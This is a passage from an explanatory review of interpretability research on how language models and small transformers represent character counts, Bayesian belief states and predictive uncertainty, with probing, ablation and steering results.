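The stronger models have a smooth, ordered curve, but it differs from Claude's. Three dimensions hold about as much of the variance as six do in Claude, and the count is easiest to decode in later layers, never in the first two. Part of the difference may come from the text, since these documents all had the same line width and those in the Claude study did not. Larger models do not always predict more newlines. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of them, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m, and Sinii and Balagansky suspect that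 the training data explain the gap. A count that is easy to decode also does not guarantee good newline prediction. The count is slightly easier to decode in the smaller of the two Pythia models, which predicts barely half as many newlines as the larger one.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, Sinii and Balagansky found that the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters. This is close to the 150-character range they examined, probably because PCA turns any smooth sequence into an arc that spans its whole range. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, extended the range in Llama. An ideal helix with one turn per 155 characters explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts up to 300. The fit is worse over the longer range because the curve doesn't make a second turn, so it is only loosely a helix.

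The reproduction by Sinii and Balagansky is purely correlational, but Todd and colleagues also intervened on the model. At a width of 150, Llama's line breaks missed the right position by 7.6 characters on average. Ablating the three main dimensions of the curve raised this error to 22.5 characters, while ablating three random dimensions had almost no effect.

They then tried to improve the model by training a small set of extra weights to bring the curve closer to an ideal helix. The training pulled the average activation for each count towards its place on the helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. Across widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the line breaks themselves brought it down to 4.6.

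Comparisons with other training targets weaken this evidence for the helix. Training the model to place the counts evenly along a straight line reduced the error to 8.4, and training it so that a probe's reading matched the count reduced it to 7.9. Most of the improvement therefore comes from making the count clearer, and the helix adds only a little. When the researchers copied just the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so the training must have changed something else in the activations that the model relies on.

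The directions that define the ideal helix come from probes, and ablating them did little harm at widths up to 150, unlike ablating the dimensions found by PCA. The count can be read from the probe directions, but the model can largely do without them. There is good evidence that Llama uses the count, but the evidence that it needs this particular shape is weaker than in Claude.

### From line breaks to other kinds of context

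The same mechanism appears in other tasks that involve a fixed length. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. They found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. The heads also work when the prompt doesn't state the length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length and part of a third. The researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end close to the shorter length.

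In these heads too, the keys for the target length and the queries for the current position lie on matching curves with the same ringing. Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output at the end of a sentence in the first task. They found this pattern near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and in haiku. These further examples are correlations, and two of the three researchers had also worked on the Claude study. Still, the examples make it less likely that the curve is peculiar to line breaks or to one model.

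The line-break study is a strong case by the three tests. The count can be decoded, and its layout preserves the order of the numbers. Changing the encoded count changes the line breaks as predicted, and the boundary heads appear to depend on the shape of the curve.

But the task is also unusually well suited to this kind of research. The count has one correct value at every token, so researchers can label thousands of examples automatically and average the activations for each value. They can also compute exactly what the model should do if the count changes. Line breaks are common in training text, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest the mechanism may be so clear because the model does this task so well.

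Much else that a model has to retain from a text is unordered, like the owner of a key, or vague, like the tone of a conversation, which has no exact value or agreed scale. A model might still place degrees of formality or suspicion along a curve, and the line-break study shows that it could compute with one. Such a curve would be harder to find, though. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching alone and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They needed the sparse features to discover what to look for, even though the quantity was one that anyone can measure by counting letters.

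## Do small transformers lay out probabilities as theory predicts?

Researchers who study belief states predict how probabilities will be arranged in a transformer before they look inside it. They write a small program that generates text from hidden causes and calculate how an ideal reader's probabilities for those causes would be arranged. They then train a transformer on the text and look for that arrangement. The researchers who studied line breaks instead found the rippled curve in Claude first and explained it afterwards.

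### Updating a belief

The program is usually a hidden Markov model. It has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and then either stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. A reader sees only the symbols. To predict the next one as well as possible, the reader needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

Suppose a process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state at each step with probability 0.9. A emits "1" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2; otherwise they emit "0". A reader who knows these numbers but hasn't seen any symbols starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5), the probabilities of A and B. If the first symbol is "1", the reader multiplies each probability by the chance that its state would emit "1", which gives (0.4, 0.1), and rescales the result to (0.8, 0.2) so that it sums to 1. The state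 may then switch, so the probability that A emits the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the new belief is (0.74, 0.26).

One formula combines these steps:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)·1)

Here η is the old belief as a row, η′ is the new one, and T(x) is the transition matrix for the observed symbol x. Each entry of T(x) is the probability that the program, starting in the row's state, emits x and moves to the column's state. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. In the example, T("1") has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26) again. This sum is also the probability the reader gave to "1" before seeing it.

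A second "1" would raise the belief in A to 0.84. A "0" instead would lower it to 0.43, below the initial 0.5, because the more recent symbol is better evidence of the current state.

### Why some beliefs form a fractal

Beliefs about three hidden states lie in a triangle, like those about the three urns, and the process determines which points a reader can reach. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) describes a process that repeats a "0", a "1" and a random bit, in that order. A reader who joins at an unknown point and sees "1" assigns probability 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed "0". If the next symbol is also "1", it must be the random bit, so the reader then knows the position. Every possible sequence leads to one of seven beliefs.

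Most of these experiments use Mess3, a process whose current state a reader can never know for certain from its output. It has three states and three symbols, A, B and C, one for each state. In the usual version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075. If the reader starts out believing the three states are equally likely, an "A" changes those probabilities to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second "A" changes them to (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a "B" changes them to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

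After an "A", the first state has a probability of at least 0.37, whatever the reader believed before, and the same is true of the other symbols and their states. So after the first symbol, no belief can fall in the small triangle around the centre where all three probabilities are below 0.37. Each new symbol also maps the whole set of possible beliefs, including this hole, to a smaller, distorted copy near one corner. The next symbol makes copies of those copies, so the pattern is a fractal with holes at ever smaller scales.

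### The fractal in the residual stream

This fractal is a far more specific prediction than a smooth arc. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested it on a transformer with four layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide. They trained it only to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences, which were up to ten symbols long. For every possible input they calculated the exact belief b and recorded the final layer's activation a. They then fitted a linear regression,

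b ≈ Wa + c

where W is a matrix and c a constant vector. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical error was roughly 0.02.

A regression with 64 input variables might be flexible enough to produce a fractal from unrelated data, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the network's inputs, the error on the other 80% was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

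*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the experiment with 16 networks and ten times as much training. The error of the linear fit kept falling, roughly as a power of the number of training steps. In one network trained ten times longer still, the error eventually rose and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't calculate the ideal beliefs exactly, so that network may have been settling on a close approximation.

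Mess3 is limited as a test because the belief and the prediction contain the same information. If the first state has probability η₁, the next symbol is "A" with probability 0.114 + 0.659η₁. Any network that predicts well must therefore contain the belief in some form. That doesn't guarantee the flat triangle, because the network's last step treats activations as logarithms of probabilities rather than as probabilities. But the experiment can't show that the network retains any information beyond what it needs to predict the next symbol.

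### Different beliefs, same next symbol

In the second process that Shai and colleagues used, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol prediction. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. After seeing the first bit, a reader who knows where the cycle starts will expect 0 or 1 next with equal probability, whatever the first bit was. But the reader's belief still depends on the first bit, because the third will equal the second if the first was 0 and be its opposite if the first was 1.

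The process has 36 belief states. After applying the linear map to the transformer's activations, the researchers compared the distances between these states with the distances that theory predicts. The theoretical distances explained 95% of the variation in the measured ones, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. The network therefore keeps distinctions that don't affect its next prediction but matter for later ones, and attention can retrieve them when they become relevant.

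The layout was less tidy than for Mess3, however. The regression failed on the final layer, as the researchers expected, because that layer needs only the information used to predict the next token. It also failed on every other layer alone, and succeeded only when they joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. The task doesn't require a linear layout. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training tends to produce a linear layout, and the theory of optimal prediction doesn't fully explain why.

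### What attention can and can't calculate

The update formula needs the previous belief to calculate the next one, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could do instead. It can let each earlier symbol make its own correction to the initial belief π, without regard to the other symbols:

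b ≈ π + Σ [P(current state | symbol s) − π]

where the sum runs over all the symbols s seen so far. In the two-state example, the latest "1" adds 0.24 to the probability of A. A "1" one step earlier adds only 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.19, because the state may have switched since, and each further step shrinks the correction by the same factor.

| Symbols seen | Exact belief in A | Sum of separate corrections |
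|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The sum is a fair approximation when the evidence is mixed, but it overshoots when the symbols agree, reaching 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. Some computation after the attention layer must bring these values back into range.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both stages in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed a fractal resembling the one the sum predicts, which differs from the belief fractal. The MLP then warped it into the belief fractal. The attention weights also shrank by the predicted factor with each additional token of distance. That factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability that the program moves to each of the other states, so it is 0.55 when x = 0.15.

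If x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative, so a symbol's correction should change sign with each step back in the sequence. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head shouldn't be able to calculate the sum. The one-head networks did form an incomplete version of the geometry, and they predicted worse than the two-head networks, which formed the full version. In the two-head networks, the heads made corrections in opposite directions.

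These results tie the geometry to particular parts of the network, which the regression alone doesn't do. But they hold best when each state emits its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and in the 2024 experiment that probability was 0.85.

### Several hidden processes at once

Real text has many hidden causes at once, such as its language, its topic and the grammar of the current sentence. Two causes with three states each have nine combinations, so a belief that covers every combination needs eight dimensions, because the nine probabilities must add up to 1. For ten such causes, it would need 59,048. If the network tracked each cause separately, ten would need only 20. Tracking them separately loses no information as long as each observed token gives independent evidence about each cause.

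Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers represent several processes jointly or separately. They ran five processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and assigned one of 432 tokens to every combination of outputs. The tokens' numbering didn't reveal the five parts. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs would vary in 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with the 135 that the joint layout would need. The main directions for each process had also become nearly perpendicular to those for the others. A network 480 dimensions wide, enough for the joint layout, gave similar results, so a lack of space doesn't explain the separate layout.

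The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Keeping a separate belief about each process now loses information, because a token that is improbable under one process may be noise, in which case it is no evidence about the others either. At every noise level, the networks compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward separating causes, even when this makes their predictions somewhat less accurate. But counting dimensions can't distinguish this bias from a general tendency to learn simple approximations first.

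### Text from more than one source

Training text also comes from many sources, and a reader may not know at first whether a sentence belongs to a manual or a forum post. Ray and colleagues generated each sequence from one of two versions of Mess3, which used the same three symbols. The reader has to infer both the source and its current state. The belief then has six entries,

(w₁b₁, w₂b₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the two sources and b₁ and b₂ the usual three-part beliefs within each. If b₁ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the first source has probability 0.9, its three entries are (0.54, 0.27, 0.09). If the evidence turns against that source and its probability falls to 0.1, they shrink to (0.06, 0.03, 0.01). Across all possible values of w₁, the triangle of beliefs shrinks to a point and so traces a cone, with nested copies of the fractal inside. The second source has its own cone,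 which widens as the first one narrows.

Ray and colleagues found both cones in a four-layer transformer. A linear map from the activations explained about 98.5% of the variation in the beliefs on held-out sequences, compared with 45% for an untrained network. The beliefs vary in five dimensions and the next-symbol predictions in only two, so this network also kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. Here, a single layer was enough to recover that information.

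According to the paper, a network could store each source's triangle at full size and keep the probabilities of the sources elsewhere, using the same total number of dimensions, instead of forming cones. The prediction of cones further assumed that the network updates and reads its beliefs by nearly linear operations. The geometry was also cleanest when training started from small weights, so the layout depends partly on how researchers train the network.

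### Does the network use its beliefs?

These experiments pass the first two tests, since the beliefs can be decoded and their layout matches the theory. The 2024 paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the transformer uses the layout to perform Bayesian updates. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes the same criticism and recommends Mess3 for such a test, because researchers can calculate the correct output for any belief. For example, if they moved an activation from (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) to (0.075, 0.85, 0.075), the probability of "A" should fall from 0.67 to 0.16, that of "B" should rise by the same amount, and that of "C" should not change.

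Even successful decoding can be misleading here. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and fitted the usual probes. In the version where the symbols revealed most about the states, the probe's error was 0.029 for trained networks and 0.032 for untrained ones. A probe that saw only the last four symbols, with no network, had an error of 0.027. This is probably because recent symbols nearly determine the belief in this process, and even an untrained network passes them on. The two-source experiment is less open to this objection, because inferring the source requires evidence from many symbols and the untrained network did much worse.

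X also swapped activations between sequences. The output changed more when the two activations came from different states than when they came from the same one, so the networks used some information about the state. The effect almost vanished when the symbols revealed little about the states. But the swaps replaced the whole activation, so they don't show whether the belief plane in particular affected the output.

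Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, using processes with two hidden variables. In a recurrent network, which carries a single state from symbol to symbol, they swapped only the part of the state that encoded the second variable. The network's later predictions changed by as much as Bayes' rule requires. This shows that the network uses that part of its state to make predictions, though the result is for a recurrent network rather than a transformer.

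Li and colleagues then trained their transformers further, on example answers that depended only on the first variable. The part of the belief about the second variable that affects the next symbol remained 98% as decodable as before, but its influence on the answers fell to 15% of the original. It still influenced the same networks' next-symbol predictions. A network can therefore use a belief for one purpose but not another, and a probe would give nearly the same reading whether or not the belief was used.

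### From toy processes to natural text

The other half of the objection is that English isn't produced by a three-state program. Shai and colleagues reply that for any body of text, some hidden Markov model can generate it, if the model may have infinitely many states. This makes the theory general but removes most of its predictive power, because nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs for such a model. Those beliefs would also need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a real language model would have to compress them. The work on separate causes suggests how it might, but only for processes that the researchers had built from separate parts.

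*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone. A linear probe on the new model's activations explained 49% of the variation in the ideal beliefs about which direction was active. The probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities.

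Much of this result doesn't depend on learning the ring, since a second transformer, trained on documents in which the direction jumped at random among the eight, reached 41% on the same test. The difference between the two transformers probably does reflect the learned transitions, because it disappeared on the part of each document before the first change, where having learned the ring doesn't help.

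Jerpelea also found that the average activations for the eight directions formed a ring in the correct order, but mostly because activations just after a change still carried traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only the stretches before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the two main components. A weaker ring remained and explained 38% of the variance, and the true order fitted it better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea did not test whether the network uses either the beliefs or the ring.

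*The Shape of Beliefs* finds curved surfaces in models trained on real text that represent the mean and spread of a distribution inferred from the prompt. The hidden causes of ordinary prose are harder to identify. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for triangles and similar shapes without knowing what they might represent, and found 13 candidate groups of features. If a group encodes a real mixture of possibilities, an activation's position within the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one set of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

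Only one of the five groups also responded to steering. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person. Steering towards a corner produced text of the intended kind 42% of the time, but one of the random groups reached 36%. The first-, second- and third-person group also failed the prediction test in the middle of the triangle, where the model would be uncertain between the corners and a belief state should differ most from a set of separate categories.

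## How do pretrained models represent uncertainty inferred from a prompt?

In the belief-state experiments, researchers built the hidden causes of the text that the transformers learned from. They can't do that for the training text of a pretrained language model, but they can control the prompt. If the prompt is a list of random numbers, they know exactly what a reader could infer from it.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave such lists to Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers. A typical prompt begins "533,460,689,432", with all the numbers drawn from a single normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the spread. The model has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, so after a comma it produces a probability for every possible next number. Researchers can compare these probabilities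 directly with the true distribution.

At the start of a list, the probabilities are nearly uniform. After about 100 numbers, they match the true distribution well. This is surprisingly early, because with a standard deviation of 100, most integers have not yet appeared and a histogram of the numbers would look ragged. The model still predicts a bell curve, so Sarfati and colleagues conclude that it is biased towards normal distributions. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) had compared such predictions with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every number seen so far and adds the bumps together. As the lists grew longer, Llama-2's predictions changed in much the same way as the kernel density estimates.

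### Curves for the mean and the spread

Sarfati and colleagues recorded activations at the commas for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. They then fixed the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200. In a PCA plot of layer 14, each set of activations forms a smooth curve ordered by the value that was varied, and the two curves are roughly perpendicular. Other Llama models and models from the OLMo and LFM families produce similar curves.

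The order is evidence of structure, but the bend is weaker evidence, for the same reason as with years. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100 largely overlap if their means are 50 apart and barely overlap if their means are 400 apart, so their similarity also levels off as the means get further apart.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations for each of the nine means and took the best match as the answer. The probes were right 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last, compared with 11% for guessing. Every comma enters the model as the same vector, so the first attention layer must already bring in enough information about the earlier numbers to estimate their mean.

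Neighbouring probes point in similar directions, and a weighted combination of the probes for 300 and 400 approximates the one for 350. Sarfati and colleagues call such a family a linear field probe. Probes for unrelated categories, such as cats and raccoons, would not blend in this way. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs of means, but its accuracy fell towards chance on more distant pairs. Sarfati and colleagues attribute this to curvature, because the direction in which the mean increases changes along a curve. But a probe with a fixed threshold at 325 would also fail to tell 600 from 650 on a straight line, since both are above the threshold. The failure to transfer is evidence of a curve only if the threshold is adjusted to the test values.

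Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, found that uncertainty about numbers can also be decoded from a different model, Llama-2-7B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They sampled 100 continuations of each number series to find out what the model would predict, then trained probes to recover the result from the model's activations before it wrote the first digit. The probes identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time, and their outputs also tracked the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the sampled predictions. However, the probes were small neural networks that read eight layers at once, so they could have done some of the calculation themselves, and their success doesn't show what shape the representation has.

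### When the numbers change

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how the model revises its estimate. They drew the first 1,000 numbers from a distribution with mean 300 and later numbers from a distribution with mean 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. After the switch, the mean of the model's prediction moved quickly to 700. Its standard deviation jumped and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. In the PCA plot, the activations moved from the region for the first distribution to the region for the second, passing through a phase of high uncertainty.

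The paper compares this with an ideal observer that assumes all the numbers come from one normal distribution. Once n new numbers have arrived, that observer's mean and standard deviation are approximately

mean = (300 × 1000 + 700n) / (1000 + n)

standard deviation = √(100² + 400² × 1000n / (1000 + n)²)

| New numbers seen | Observer's mean | Observer's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 |
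| 100 | 336 | 152 |
| 300 | 392 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 224 |

Llama adapts much faster than this observer, which is ideal only if the source never changes. A Bayesian observer that allows for changes can also adapt quickly, so Llama's speed doesn't mean it does better than Bayesian inference. Suppose the observer assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change at each number, and treats every integer from 0 to 999 as equally likely just after a change. The number 700 has a probability of about 1 in 750,000 under the old distribution, so a single 700 raises the probability that the source has changed from 0.1% to 43%, and a second one raises it to 99.8%.

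Transformers can learn to reason in this way. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small ones on sequences of 30 examples in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed once, somewhere between the tenth and the twentieth example. The best possible prediction is

ŷ = Σ α_k m_k

where m_k is the prediction that uses only the examples after a change at position k, and α_k is the probability that the change happened there. The trained transformers closely matched this formula. They also made larger errors before the change than a version that knew when it would come, which is the price of being prepared for it. These networks had practised on thousands of such changes, though, while Llama had only its general training.

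By this stricter standard, Llama's spread settles slowly. A reader who had recognised the change could estimate the new standard deviation to within about 13% from 30 numbers. A single process, in which the old distribution gradually loses weight in the prediction, could explain why the mean appears to settle faster than the spread. If the prediction is a mixture that still gives the old distribution a weight of 5%, its mean is 680, which looks almost settled, but its standard deviation is 133, a third too high.

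When the researchers alternated between the two distributions every 1,000 numbers, later transitions were faster and the activations took a more direct path. The model appears to pick up the pattern of switching as well as the numbers, although the researchers call this early evidence.

### Steering the mean from 300 to 500

If the curve represents the model's estimate, moving an activation along it should change the estimate. Sarfati and colleagues started from last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and tried to shift the prediction to 500. One method moved the activation halfway along a straight line by adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The prediction's mean rose to 500, but its standard deviation rose far above 100. When they instead followed a curve fitted through the average activations for the intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed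 close to 100. Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar contrast with days of the week.

The paper explains the difference by the bend in the curve, which a straight line leaves. At the last layer it is possible to be more specific. After this layer, the model only rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token, called a logit. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. For a normal distribution, the logit of the number x is, up to a constant,

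−(x − μ)² / 2σ²

If we ignore the rescaling, moving halfway along a straight line averages the logits of the two endpoints. With means of 300 and 700 and σ = 100, the average is

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / 4σ² = −(x − 500)² / 2σ² − 2

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation as before. If the model's predictions were exactly normal, steering in a straight line would work.

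The likely problem is in the tails. When the mean is 300, the logit for 700 should be 8 below the peak, which makes 700 about 3,000 times less likely than 300. Such numbers almost never occur, so the model loses little if it makes them somewhat too likely. Suppose, for illustration, that its logits never fall more than 5 below the peak:

| Number | Logit when mean is 300 | Logit when mean is 700 | Average | Average with exact logits |
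|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | −5 | −2.5 | −4 |
| 500 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 700 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −4 |

With exact logits, the halfway prediction makes 300 about one seventh as likely as 500. The shallower tails raise this to 61%, so the prediction spreads over the whole range between the old and new means. Following the curve avoids this because the curve passes through the average activation for a mean of 500, which already produces the right prediction.

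The experiment is also limited because it changes activations after the final layer, which is close to editing the output directly. Replacing an activation with one the model produces for a mean of 500 should make the model predict a mean of 500, whatever the shape of the path. The experiment does show that straight-line steering can change a quantity the researcher meant to leave alone. But to show that the model uses the curve to estimate the mean, researchers would have to intervene in earlier layers, before the estimate is complete.

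Steering with the probes gave similar results. Moving along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again inflated the spread. A path that changed direction along with the family of probes kept the spread steady, but only for means between 300 and 500.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation for any combination of mean and spread by adding a separate displacement for each, but this failed. A possible reason is that, apart from a constant, the mean enters the expanded formula for the logit only through the term μx/σ², so its effect depends on the standard deviation. Raising the mean by 100 adds 0.01x to the logits when the standard deviation is 100 but 0.04x when it is 50, so the same displacement cannot be right for both.

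An independent researcher repeated the experiments and found the same curves, the same response to the switch and the same contrast in steering. Summing separate displacements failed again, working near the starting combination but getting worse further away. Only the similarity between the blended and trained probes did not reproduce. It was much lower than the paper reports, even when the researcher ran the original code. The family of probes still varied smoothly, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the main conclusion.

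### An axis for entropy

A standard deviation makes sense for numbers but not for a choice between "cat" and "piano". Entropy measures the spread of any distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the possible tokens. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits.

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested whether the value vectors in a model's last layer encode the entropy of its next-token prediction. A value vector holds the information that an attention head can copy from a token position. They concatenated the value vectors of all the heads at the last token of each prompt, applied PCA across prompts, and compared each prompt's position on the first principal component with the entropy.

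They also designed a task in which the right amount of uncertainty can be calculated. The prompt contains up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word without a label. More examples give an ideal observer more evidence, so the observer's entropy falls. The table lists rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities order the prompts identically and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It omits the signs because the direction of a PCA axis is arbitrary.

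| Model | Main axis and the model's entropy, mixed prompts | Main axis and the ideal observer's entropy, labelling task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | about 0.65 |
| Phi-2 | 0.34 | about 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.32 | about 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not given | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | not given | 0.03 |

The results support a narrower claim than the paper's summary, which describes a single dominant axis that correlates strongly with entropy across six model families, the sixth being Mistral. On mixed prompts, the correlation is modest in two of the three models, and on mathematics prompts it drops to 0.14 in Pythia and 0.16 in Phi-2. The axis isn't always dominant either. The first two components explain 51% of the variance in Llama on mixed prompts but only 14% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That model compresses its keys and values into a smaller shared vector, and Agarwal and colleagues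 suggest that this prevents it from updating along the axis.

One of the controls is also hard to interpret. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the words, the position on the axis stopped following the number of examples. They expected this because they reasoned that shuffled labels carry no evidence. But their formula for the ideal observer depends only on the numbers of positive and negative labels, which shuffling doesn't change. The result suggests the axis responds to whether the labels fit the words, which is different from the uncertainty the researchers calculated.

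### Removing the axis

To find out whether the models use the axis, Agarwal and colleagues removed it from Pythia-410M during the labelling task. If u is a vector of length 1 along the axis and v a value vector, the operation is

v′ = v − (v·u)u

They first removed the axis from layers 12 and 23, one layer at a time. The correlation between an activation's position on the axis and the model's entropy fell from about 0.3 to nearly zero, while removing a random axis hardly changed it. This comparison carries little information because removing the axis sets every activation's position on it to zero, and a constant can't correlate with anything.

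Behaviour is the informative measure. Removing the entropy axis left the model's entropy about as close to the ideal observer's as before, and did not consistently do more damage than removing a random axis. Removing the entropy axis from five layers at once changed the accuracy of the model's uncertainty by less than 1%, while removing random axes from the same layers slightly improved it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis is a privileged readout of uncertainty. "Privileged" means that an observer can learn more about the model's uncertainty from this axis than from a random one. "Readout" means that the axis reflects a calculation that doesn't depend on it, just as a car's speedometer shows its speed but holding the needle still doesn't slow the car down. Alternatively, the axis may contribute to the calculation, but the model can do without it because other directions carry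 the same information. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. A correlation of 0.3 also leaves most of the variation in entropy unexplained, so even a model that relied on this axis would need other sources of information about its uncertainty.

Finding a correlate of entropy in the last layer is not very surprising. The final activation determines the probability of every token, and therefore the entropy, and the last layer's value vectors are computed only a few steps earlier. Many quantities that affect the prediction should correlate with entropy at this point, such as whether the text is in the middle of a common phrase.

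The last layer also contains neurons that adjust entropy. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied them in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B and found them in several other models, including Pythia-410M and Phi-2. These neurons write to directions that barely affect the logits directly, but they make the activation longer. The model then rescales the activation to a standard size, which shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the logits. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%, and the entropy is 0.64 bits. If the rescaling halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The entropy rises to 1.20 bits, but the tokens stay in the same order.

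Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron at its average value, with and without letting the rescaling respond. Preventing the rescaling from responding removed much of the effect on the model's predictions for six of these neurons in GPT-2, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. This is stronger evidence that the model uses its uncertainty representation than the entropy axis provides. The mechanism depends on a geometric quantity, the length of the activation, but does not require a curve. An entropy axis would be more informative if it appeared in an early layer or tracked uncertainty about something other than the next token.

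### Do models act on what they infer?

The normal-distribution experiments give good evidence that a pretrained model's uncertainty can be decodable and structured, at least for numbers. Neither those experiments nor the entropy axis shows that the model needs that structure to make its predictions. Whether a model acts on a probability it has inferred is a further question, and most of the evidence on it so far comes from behaviour.

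Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one hidden number could account for everything a model does in a given case. The cases included patients who might need a test for kidney disease and players who might be the villain in the party game Werewolf. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that the log-odds of choosing an action rise in a straight line with the log-odds of a hidden belief z:

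log-odds(action) = α + β × log-odds(z)

They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. The probabilities these models stated in words provided over 90% of this predictive power alone. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their decisions often changed when the same choice was presented as a bet.

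A model's stated probability can omit information that affects its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of illness, but recommends treatment more often for those who later turn out to be ill. Its choices then contain information that the stated probability lacks, so that probability can't fully capture the belief behind them.

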